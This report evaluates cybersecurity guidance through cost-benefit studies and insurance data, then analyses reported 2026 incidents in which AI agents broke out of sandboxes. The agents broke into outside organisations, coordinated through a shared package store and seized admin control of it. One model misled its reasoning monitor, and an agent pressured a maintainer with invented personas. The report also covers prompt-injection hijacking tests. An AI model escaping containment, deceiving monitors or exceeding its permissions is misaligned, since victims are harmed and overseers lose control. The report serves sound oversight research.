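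Short programming tasks leave out much of ordinary work. Companies may have code review, automatic checks and pre-approved libraries, which could prevent or catch mistakes. They also have old systems and competing deadlines, which could make good advice harder to follow. The comparison with Stack Overflow is also dated, because many programmers now ask an AI model for code. Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it, but they tested a 2022 model, and current models are much more capable.

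### Testing and writing a rule

NIST could have tested its composition rules before agencies copied them. By around the time NIST published the appendix, Yan, Blackwell and Anderson had already tested different kinds of password advice on about 300 students. Weir and colleagues note that a limited dictionary attack cracked 32% of passwords in the group given ordinary advice. Such experiments don't have to be large. If one rule leaves 10% of passwords easy to guess and another leaves 5%, a study with about 435 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

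Such experiments work best when researchers can observe the result quickly. Testing a rule meant to prevent a rare intrusion may take thousands of organisations and several years, and by then the technology may have changed. In such cases an agency could publish the rule untested and say so beside it. In the 2004 appendix, the warning about the lack of data appeared several pages before the table of numbers, so anyone who used only the table or the spreadsheet could miss it. A note beside each figure, such as "based on English text, not tested on real passwords", would have been harder to miss.

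The developer studies also support more specific instructions. NIST's current text tells organisations to protect stored passwords with "a suitable password hashing scheme" and to make each guess take an attacker as much computing work as practical, and it refers readers to other NIST documents for approved methods. An expert can work from that, but a freelancer who thinks Base64 is secure also needs the name of a suitable function, settings for it and a short program that runs. Somebody has to test that program and replace it when the method becomes obsolete, because programmers will keep copying the old one. NIST could keep such examples on a web page, as it does with its incident response resources, and leave the general requirement in the formal document.

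## Cost-benefit studies, surveys and insurance data

An experiment can compare two password rules, but it cannot show whether a whole standard was worth its cost to the country. NIST has hired economists to estimate this for many of its programmes, including three in computer security. Each study depends on a guess about what would have happened if NIST had done nothing.

### DES and role-based access control

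Leech and Chinworth (2001), in *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program*, tried to survey makers of encryption products. The survey failed, so they used Federal Reserve data on banks' operating costs from 1977 to 1982 to estimate how much banks saved by replacing paper and face-to-face transactions with electronic ones. They assumed that without NIST, industry would have agreed on an encryption standard three to six years later. Each dollar of government spending returned $58 if the delay was three years and $145 if it was six.

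The length of the delay is a guess, and doubling it made the result two and a half times as large. The estimate may also overstate the benefit of DES, because some banks would probably have gone electronic without it, using another cipher or accepting more risk.

In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a job, such as bank teller, and then assigns people to that job. NIST published a formal model of it in 1992. *The Economic Impact of Role-Based Access Control* (Gallaher, O'Connor and Kropp, 2002) forecast savings of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010) examined what had happened since, drawing on organisations that employed two million people.

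The estimated savings for a financial company with 10,000 employees were $1.4 million a year, against set-up costs of $2.4 million, so the company would recover its money in under two years of use. About four-fifths of the savings across the economy came from making it easier to review and maintain access rules. The forecasters in the 2002 study were careful and knew the technology well, but they had not put a figure on that benefit because the main laws that made such reviews necessary were new or had not yet passed.

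O'Connor and Loomis credited NIST with $1.1 billion of the savings, or $249 for every dollar it spent. They assumed that without NIST, everything would have happened a year later and software companies would have paid slightly more for development. A one-year delay pushes the benefits of the final year, 2009, out of the study period. Those net benefits were $1,104 million, which is nearly all of NIST's credit. If the study had ended in 2008, the same method would have credited NIST with about $860 million for the same work.

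### The $250 billion estimate for AES

When *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) came out, NIST announced a return of $1,976 for every dollar spent. The study began with an online survey of government agencies, companies that use encryption, and suppliers of encryption products. Professional associations forwarded many of the invitations, and NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser wrote a covering note. Of the 169 people who responded, 74 gave enough figures to calculate a benefit. Half of the 74 were suppliers, and only four worked for public agencies.

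Leech and colleagues expected that, without the AES competition, several ciphers would have competed from 1997 until about 2005, when industry might have settled on something like Camellia, a similar Japanese cipher. AES ran about six times faster than Triple DES, the stopgap it replaced, so respondents who used encryption estimated, for example, how much larger their budgets would have been in that case with slower processing. Suppliers estimated the sales they would have lost.

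To estimate the savings from avoided breaches, the researchers took the number of breaches each company reported, assumed it would have been higher if the company had used one more encryption algorithm, and multiplied the increase by a published average cost. This is one of the weaker parts of the study, because most intruders steal a password or exploit a software flaw rather than break a cipher.

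The researchers then scaled up the answers in two steps. First, they used a statistical model to predict the benefits for the other 95 respondents from their industry and type of organisation. Second, for each industry with at least ten respondents, they divided the industry's total benefits by the share of its workers that those respondents' organisations employed.

| Who is counted | Benefits, as valued in 2017 | Return per dollar NIST spent |
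|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents who gave figures | $3.6 billion | $29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.9 billion | $70 |
| Seven whole sectors of the economy | $250.6 billion | $1,976 |

The researchers attributed more than half of the $8.9 billion to respondents who gave no usable figures. The second step affects the total even more. The thirteen respondents from health care and social assistance worked for organisations with 0.45% of the sector's jobs, so the researchers multiplied their $555 million by about 224 and got $124.4 billion, half of the national total. In the information sector, where respondents' organisations had 58% of the jobs, the estimate was only $1.9 billion. If health care had gained as much per employee as the information sector, the national total would be about $140 billion.

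The method assumes that organisations that did not respond benefited as much per employee as those that did. That is doubtful, because people who belong to security associations and answer a 35-minute survey on encryption probably work for organisations that use a lot of it.

The estimated return also depends heavily on the assumed history. Only about 12% of the benefits the 74 respondents reported had arrived by the end of 2005. If a common replacement had appeared then and the benefits of AES had stopped, the return for this group would drop from $29 to about $3.50 per dollar. That is probably too low, since Leech and colleagues expected some fragmentation to continue and companies replace their systems slowly. But it is much closer to Schneier's view. In *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), he doubted that the benefits were in the billions, because cryptographers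 would have produced another acceptable cipher, though he still thought the benefits far outweighed the costs. Schneier had helped design Twofish, the cipher respondents most often named as the likely alternative.

The $250 billion also includes interest of 7% a year up to 2017, so it is not a sum of yearly savings. Without that interest, the value in 1996 would be about $61 billion. The ratio counts only NIST's costs. It leaves out the NSA's work on the competition and what users spent on switching, although more than three-quarters of companies that used encryption said the change required significant upgrades.

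Leech and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because it omits some industries and some benefits. But they accept in an appendix that the true figure could be much lower or much higher, and that they cannot quantify the most important source of uncertainty. The result for the 74 respondents is therefore the most useful. It stays above the break-even point even with a very unfavourable assumption about 2005, whereas the national figure depends mainly on how one scales up a few answers.

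All three studies concern technologies that succeeded. The AES report compares its result with those of 23 other NIST projects, whose returns ranged from $3 to $113 per dollar. None of these projects lost money, so NIST either chooses projects very well or tends to commission studies of its successes. The studies also counted savings in everyday operations, such as cheaper bank transactions, less staff time reviewing access rules, and faster encryption. A guideline on handling incidents offers few savings of that kind, so its return could be much smaller.

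### How many organisations use the guidance

Even successful standards spread slowly. Companies in the AES survey first adopted the cipher in 2010 on average, nine years after NIST published it. O'Connor and Loomis estimated that role-based access control (RBAC) covered 11% of employees at large organisations in 2002 and 41% in 2009, counting anyone with at least some permissions managed through roles. NIST makes a stronger claim on its project page, that most users in enterprises of 500 or more "were using RBAC" by 2010.

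Use of the Cybersecurity Framework is harder to measure, because organisations choose how to reach its outcomes. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used it in 2015 and predicted 50% by 2020. In a 2016 survey of 338 security and IT professionals for the software company Tenable, 29% said their organisation used it, a smaller share than used the payment card industry's standard. Such surveys leave out most small businesses with nobody in charge of security. A company can also say it uses the framework whether it has read it once or reorganised its whole security programme around it.

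GAO has pressed federal agencies for better figures. Each of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, has a lead agency that is supposed to help companies protect themselves. In 2018 GAO found that none of these agencies had measured how far companies in its sector had implemented the framework. Four years later, agencies had done so in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and not started in the other nine. In January 2024 GAO reported on protection against ransomware in four sectors and again found that the lead agencies did not know how widely companies had adopted the recommended practices. Ten years after NIST published the framework, the government therefore did not know how many of the companies it was written for were using it, or whether it helped them.

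The government knows more about its own agencies. In the 2020 fiscal year, 18 years after Congress passed FISMA, inspectors general rated the security programmes of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies as effective. Those ratings mostly measure how well an agency manages its programme, so they are not a reliable guide to whether it avoided serious breaches.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

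Britain has better evidence on outcomes. Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate introduced in 2014, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, control over user access, protection against malware, and software updates. Companies can certify themselves through a reviewed questionnaire or pay for Cyber Essentials Plus, in which an assessor tests their systems. In the government's 2024 survey, 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme and 3% said they followed it.

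An evaluation that the government published in October 2024 relied mainly on surveys and interviews. About four in five users were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks, though people who have paid for a certificate have a reason to rate it favourably. The government also reported that organisations with the controls made 92% fewer insurance claims.

Researchers at Lancaster University tested the controls more directly in 2015. They took 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet and worked out what each would do to the networks of four small companies. The networks were open to attack without the controls. The researchers judged that the controls would fully mitigate about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities and partly mitigate most of the others. Software updates accounted for much of this. But testing against known vulnerabilities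 favours updates, because the manufacturer has often released a fix by the time a flaw becomes public. The researchers also assumed that companies applied the controls properly, which real companies often fail to do.

Insurers can compare customers' security practices with their later claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off unnecessary services, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that did not. Companies that fixed serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have one. The insurer Coalition, which scans its customers' systems from outside, reported that customers with remote desktop software exposed to the internet were about two and a half times as likely to claim in 2023. Scanning avoids one weakness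 of Marsh McLennan's method, which relies on customers to answer questionnaires accurately.

Estimates of how well multi-factor authentication works differ widely. Marsh McLennan found that companies using it were only 1.4 times less likely to have an incident, whereas a 2023 study by Microsoft researchers found that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by more than 99%. Both may be right, because Microsoft counted individual accounts and Marsh McLennan counted companies. To get into a company, an attacker needs only one account without the protection, or a way in that requires no password.

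### How careful firms could produce the 92%

Suppose that 100,000 companies have cyber insurance and that the certificate has no effect. Of these, 20,000 are careful, with competent staff and prompt updates, and 1 in 1,000 of them makes a claim each year. The other 80,000 are careless, and 20 in 1,000 of them make a claim each year. Half of the careful companies get certified because it takes them little extra work, but only 200 of the careless ones do.

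| | Companies | Claims in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, careful | 10,000 | 10 |
| Certified, careless | 200 | 4 |
| Uncertified, careful | 10,000 | 10 |
| Uncertified, careless | 79,800 | 1,596 |

The 10,200 certified companies make 14 claims (0.14%), and the 89,800 uncertified companies make 1,606 (1.79%). The certified group's claim rate is therefore 92% lower, although getting a certificate made no company safer.

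This requires a large difference between careful and careless companies. If careful companies were instead a quarter as likely to claim as careless ones, the same pattern of certification would produce 71% fewer claims, and the certificate would have to account for the rest of the reduction. The real 92% could reflect both a useful scheme and a good deal of self-selection, but we can't tell from the figure alone how much each contributes.

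The insurance itself could add to the difference. Small British organisations that certify can receive a policy with up to £25,000 of cover at no extra charge. Some may forget they have it or decide that a small loss is not worth claiming for. If the comparison includes such policies, fewer claims do not necessarily mean fewer breaches. Other biases can make certification look less effective than it is, because companies that expect to be attacked have more reason to get certified, and better monitoring detects incidents that others miss.

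The wealth manager St. James's Place required its more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and later reported an 80% fall in security incidents. Since careless businesses had to certify too, self-selection explains less of this result. But there was no comparison group, so other improvements over the same period may account for some of the fall.

### Separating guidance from the firms that follow it

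The findings agree most on basic maintenance. Although the Lancaster test, Marsh McLennan's questionnaires and Coalition's scans have different weaknesses, each supports fixing known flaws quickly or exposing fewer services to the internet. This is good evidence that those controls work, but weaker evidence that publishing guidance about them helps, because a company may have updated its software without reading any guidance.

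A better study would offer help at random. The government could choose half of a group of small uncertified companies by lottery and offer them free certification and a few hours with an engineer. Researchers would then compare all the companies that received the offer, including those that turned it down, with all those that did not. If they compared only the companies that accepted, the results would again be skewed because careful companies would be more likely to accept. Insurers could supply claims data, and outside scans could show within weeks whether companies had fixed their systems.

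Claims are rare, so the study would have to be large. If 1.8% of companies normally claim each year and certification halves that, researchers would need about 2,600 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming every company accepted the offer. If only half accepted, researchers would need about 12,000 in each group. A large customer could run a similar study more cheaply by requiring all its suppliers to certify but setting their deadlines by lottery. Suppliers with later deadlines would serve as the comparison group until they had to certify.

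Durumeric and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind after Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, was discovered in April 2014. They looked for servers that were still vulnerable and emailed a randomly chosen half of the operators first. About 40% of that group fixed the flaw within roughly a week, compared with 27% of those not yet emailed. The email told operators which of their machines had the flaw and how to fix it, which a general guideline cannot do.

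## Incident reports from AI agents and the lessons that recur

Insurance claims show how often security fails, but incident reports are more useful for learning why. In 2026, several organisations published reports on AI agents that had acted outside their limits. Readers can check whether each failure was new, so that no earlier guidance could have prevented it, or whether somebody had already published the remedy and the difficulty was getting people to use it.

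### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems before it releases them. For these tests it switches off some safeguards and runs the agents in a sandbox meant to have no internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package store with a shared login. In July 2026 agents exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

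The victim went public first. On 16 July Hugging Face, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but did not yet know who was running it. OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. Its technical report of 26 August describes a series of earlier signs:

- **20 April:** An agent left a file in the package store, the first time OpenAI knows of an agent doing so.
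- **12 May:** Agents began leaving messages for one another there.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.
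- **5 July:** After the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared login and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was, although colleagues had seen it in May.

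OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors the models' written reasoning. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### One evaluator, several developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the search of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had identified three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In one, the model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

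All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Neither company had properly checked this beforehand or monitored the tests. The instructions also did not limit where Claude could search. NIST's guide to security testing, SP 800-115, had recommended in 2008 that human testers agree in writing which systems they may attack and which they must leave alone.

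Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI of a similar case involving OpenAI's models, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. That week Meta confirmed that one of its models also compromised an outside organisation during an Irregular test, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular declined to say whether it had found the same problem at other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

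In both an Anthropic and an OpenAI case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Irregular later pointed out that somebody can register a matching name after a test has been designed, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. RFC 2606, a document internet engineers wrote in 1999, prevents this problem by reserving names ending in ".test" and ".example", among others, so that nobody can register them. If a test designer wants more realistic names, it matters even more that the machines are offline.

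Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because Claude's written reasoning described the real systems as simulated. But after further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. One model, Mythos 5, still attacked the systems when researchers made it clearer that they were real, unless the evidence was unambiguous.

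Some of Anthropic's new monitors, which review a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. OpenAI's confidence in monitoring reasoning may therefore be justified for the incident it studied but not for others. Separate monitors that can block actions in real time reliably detected such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

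### A British test on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began a cyber evaluation on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

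AISI had not restricted which websites the agents could contact or told the agents how they could use the internet. No system was monitoring the evaluation as it ran, but AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff contained the incident within about an hour.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access when models were less capable, and acknowledges that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough. Its own sandboxing guidelines recommend adapting the sandbox to each evaluation's design. The failure therefore had little to do with a lack of knowledge within the institute.

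### Other cases from developers' training and tests

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by suspected OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The activity began in May, during tasks that were meant to let agents read the internet but not write to it (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, 2026). The agents kept posting after the site's administrator started deleting their pages.

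OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. It said, in comments quoted by the Israeli news site CTech, that the industry had no "clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI promised to publish its own framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary one would be enough.

An executive at the security company Mitiga lists several more cases in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* One is a breach of the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. The article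 does not explain which technical safeguards failed.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions on outside connections and queried an external chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run. Twenty-five days earlier, it had published a plan to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, which included tighter limits on outbound connections. Some of that work was still under way, so the September case does not show that the finished controls would fail.

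### Agents in everyday use

Agents have also failed outside developers' laboratories. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from the ones that run their finished applications. NIST's first Cybersecurity Framework had listed that separation as an outcome in 2014.

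That same month, an outsider inserted an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. A mistake in the instruction's text apparently kept it from working. Amazon had given part of its build system more access to the code than that part needed. In 2022, NIST's framework for secure software development, SP 800-218, had recommended that companies protect their code from tampering.

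In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. During a long session the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost that instruction. The agent started deleting her inbox, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. OWASP, a volunteer security group, had recommended in 2023 that a person approve an agent's actions, and had said that software outside the model could enforce this.

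### Safeguards that already existed on paper

| Incident | Date of event | Date disclosed | Missing safeguard | Earlier publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | Separate logins; limits on what shared services can reach | SP 800-53, AC-6 and SC-7(5) |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Offline test machines; written limits on targets | SP 800-53, SC-7(5); SP 800-115 |
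| Anthropic model, fourth case | January 2026 | After 31 August 2026 | Offline test machines | SP 800-53, SC-7(5) |
| OpenAI and Meta models in Irregular's tests | Not published | Early August 2026 | Offline test machines; reserved names for targets | SP 800-53, SC-7(5); RFC 2606 |
| AISI evaluation | 25–28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | Allowlist of websites; live monitoring | SP 800-53, SC-7(5) and SI-4; AISI's sandboxing guidelines |
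| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | From May 2026 | 4 September 2026, by outsiders | Enforced read-only access | SP 800-53, AC-6 |
| Gemini and three companies | May 2026 | About four months later | Prompt detection or notice | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Not given | To Australia, 84 days after the breach | Prompt notice to the victim | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 |
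| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | Complete limits on outside connections | SP 800-53, SC-7(5) |
| Amazon Q | July 2025 | July 2025 | Restricted access to code | SP 800-218 |
| Replit agent | July 2025 | July 2025, by the user | Separate live database | Cybersecurity Framework 1.0 |
| OpenClaw and an inbox | February 2026 | February 2026, by the user | Approval enforced outside the model | OWASP's 2023 list of risks |

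Such matches are easy to find in hindsight. SP 800-53 contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, so almost any failure will seem to match one of them. A stricter test is whether the safeguard would have prevented the harm if it had been applied the way an assessor would normally check it.

Irregular's cases pass that test, because the models could not have attacked anyone from machines that were really offline. Replit's case also passes, because an agent cannot delete a live database it cannot reach. The Hugging Face case is less clear. OpenAI blocked direct internet connections, so an assessor checking the default-deny rule might have approved the set-up without asking what the package store could reach. The agents also exploited flaws in the store's software that its developer did not know about. Separate logins would have made the attack harder, but OpenAI had already withdrawn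 the shared login by the time agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How long disclosure took

For three of the cases, the organisations published enough dates to separate the time before discovery from the time after it.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to public report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| AISI evaluation | 3 days | 7 days | 10 days |
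| Earliest of Anthropic's three cases | 85–114 days | 6 days | 91–120 days |

The AISI figures use the publication date in Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026). The figure for Anthropic is a range because the company dated its earliest incidents only to April. Its fourth case took even longer, more than seven months from the event to the public report.

These organisations reported the incidents fairly quickly once they understood what had happened, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have saved little time. Better monitoring could have saved months. But this depends on what counts as discovery. OpenAI made its first announcement one day after it linked its agents to Hugging Face. Counting from around 26 May, when an internal team noticed forbidden internet access, the first announcement took about eight weeks and the full report took three months.

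Late discovery also makes it harder for victims to investigate. The Mitiga executive notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Anthropic notified its evaluator and the affected organisations 88 to 117 days after its earliest incident, so a victim might already have deleted the relevant logs. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions.

### New, undisclosed and unused lessons

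Parts of the Hugging Face attack were new. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of agents attacking systems without authorisation. Agents in runs that were meant to be separate shared tools and credentials, and developed rules for communicating. Computer scientists have warned since the 1970s that programs can pass messages through shared resources, but they mostly worried about programs that someone had designed to leak information. Few people would have expected agents to set up such a channel to help them with a test.

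Older guidance also rarely covers a model persuading its own monitor that a real target was simulated. A drafter could have recommended stronger isolation in general, but could not have described this specific failure in advance. To learn lessons like these, organisations need research and quick publication of the facts.

Other lessons stayed within one organisation. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, but nobody outside the company could learn from that. After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic began searching for its own cases within two days, found them the next day and told Irregular three days after that. One of those cases occurred in June, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Given how quickly Anthropic responded in July, it might have fixed the problem before the June case if OpenAI had announced the May episode promptly. But it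 might also have paid less attention to an earlier announcement, because nobody had yet broken into a well-known company.

The remedy for undisclosed lessons is a duty to report them or a safe way to share them. More guidance would not help, because its drafters cannot include lessons they have not been told about. Companies also need to pass warnings on internally, as OpenAI's experience in May and June shows.

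Most of the safeguards in the table belong to a third group, published advice that the organisation did not apply. The remedy depends on why the organisation did not apply it. Anthropic and Irregular thought their machines were offline, so they needed to test this before each evaluation by trying to connect to the internet. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside evaluators must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI knew its agents were online and had accepted the risk, so it needed a rule to review that decision whenever it tested a more capable model. Users of Replit and OpenClaw depended on the product's design, and safer default settings would have protected even those who never read guidance.

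New guidance can help when people know an old safeguard but do not realise that it applies. Anthropic observed that a test range containing only fictional targets may seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. An evaluator who thinks that way could know the default-deny rule well and never consider using it there. A short document explaining that a capable agent is itself a source of risk, with a procedure for checking its connections, might have changed how that evaluator built the range.

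### Why the counts disagree

The number of incidents depends on the sources used and on what counts as a separate incident. The Mitiga executive estimated that four developers disclosed roughly 30 between July and October 2026, but counted more than 80 from their reports and other documented cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Irregular argued that its cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario, although they affected several organisations. The US agencies' definition of a control incident would exclude the Amazon case because an attacker wrote the instruction.

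Rates are also hard to compare. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first search found incidents in about one run in 23,500. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, but AISI gave every agent internet access in a difficult test, whereas Anthropic searched a large collection of runs in which Claude could have obtained it. Neither figure indicates how often an ordinary customer's agent will take similar actions.

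Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from a few developers and evaluators that investigated themselves and decided what to publish. They keep transcripts, which most companies using agents do not, and they give their agents unusually dangerous tasks. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to report, and even a careful search can miss cases, as Anthropic found. After discovering a fourth case, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

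### Reporting channels in aviation and cybersecurity

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, provided there was no accident or crime. People have less to fear from reporting to NASA because it is not the regulator and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports.

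An engineer who saw agents leaving messages in OpenAI's package store in May had no equivalent place to report it. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, as well as a compulsory repository overseen by the federal government. Removing a name may not be enough to protect the source, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, whereas thousands of pilots might plausibly have made the same error on approach to an airport.

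Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has given each publicly known software vulnerability its own number, which companies can use to check whether they run an affected version and whether a fix exists. This also works for some agent products. In 2025, a CVE number was assigned to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email. But CVE is poorly suited to recording that a model ignores evidence that it is attacking a real company. The same model may behave differently with different tools, and the developer may have no patch to offer.

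The former Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major incidents across organisations. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from government and industry. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email. The board could not compel testimony. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies.

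No comparable public body investigates agent incidents. OpenAI invited METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face case. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also plans to use METR. These reviewers can challenge a company's account, but they depend on agreements with the organisations they investigate, and one small group, METR, does much of the work.

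The existing AI channels fill only part of the gap. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum doesn't treat accidents as a separate category and takes no part in compulsory reporting. It also warns against deadlines that leave too little time for analysis, a concern that Anthropic's revised explanation supports. But early warnings are useful too. Anthropic privately alerted Irregular three days before publishing its first report, and Irregular told OpenAI about its own case two days after that alert. A short early notice followed by a fuller report would provide both early warning and time for analysis.

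Public databases cover more companies in less detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry on the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and people review them. It had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). An engineer can learn little from either database about a failure that a company has kept secret.

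McGregor, who leads the organisation behind the database, thinks accidents are harder to share than security flaws because records that help a company improve its product can also help someone sue it. Companies already cooperate on security, where they have a common enemy. He suggests governments could start with their own systems, because they use AI extensively and have a direct interest in recording its failures.

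## Security tests of AI agents and their defences

Few companies publish how their agents fail in use, so most measurements of agent security come from tests in which researchers attack agents. These tests have mostly used prompt injection, and the results support firm advice that companies should assume some planted instructions will get through and limit the harm an agent can do when that happens. It is less clear which defences stop the most attacks, because the answer changes with each new model and set of attacks.

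### The hijacking test of January 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 test of how often prompt injections could hijack an agent. The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from the Swiss university ETH Zurich in which agents handle office work, travel, Slack messages and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction to do a different task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

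The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and testers from the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's set-up.

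Both measurements used the same model. The 11% figure reflected only its resistance to attacks that were already public, so a guideline to pick a model with a low score on a published test would have misled readers.

An average can also hide how serious the successful attacks are. CAISI reported that attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The agent rarely completed the elaborate theft, but it often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could let an attacker take over the computer. A company can remove that risk by not letting its agent run programs.

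The percentages are out of date because the model is two years old, but the method is still useful. NIST released the extended test suite as *AgentDojo-Inspect* so that others could build on it.

### A competition against 13 models

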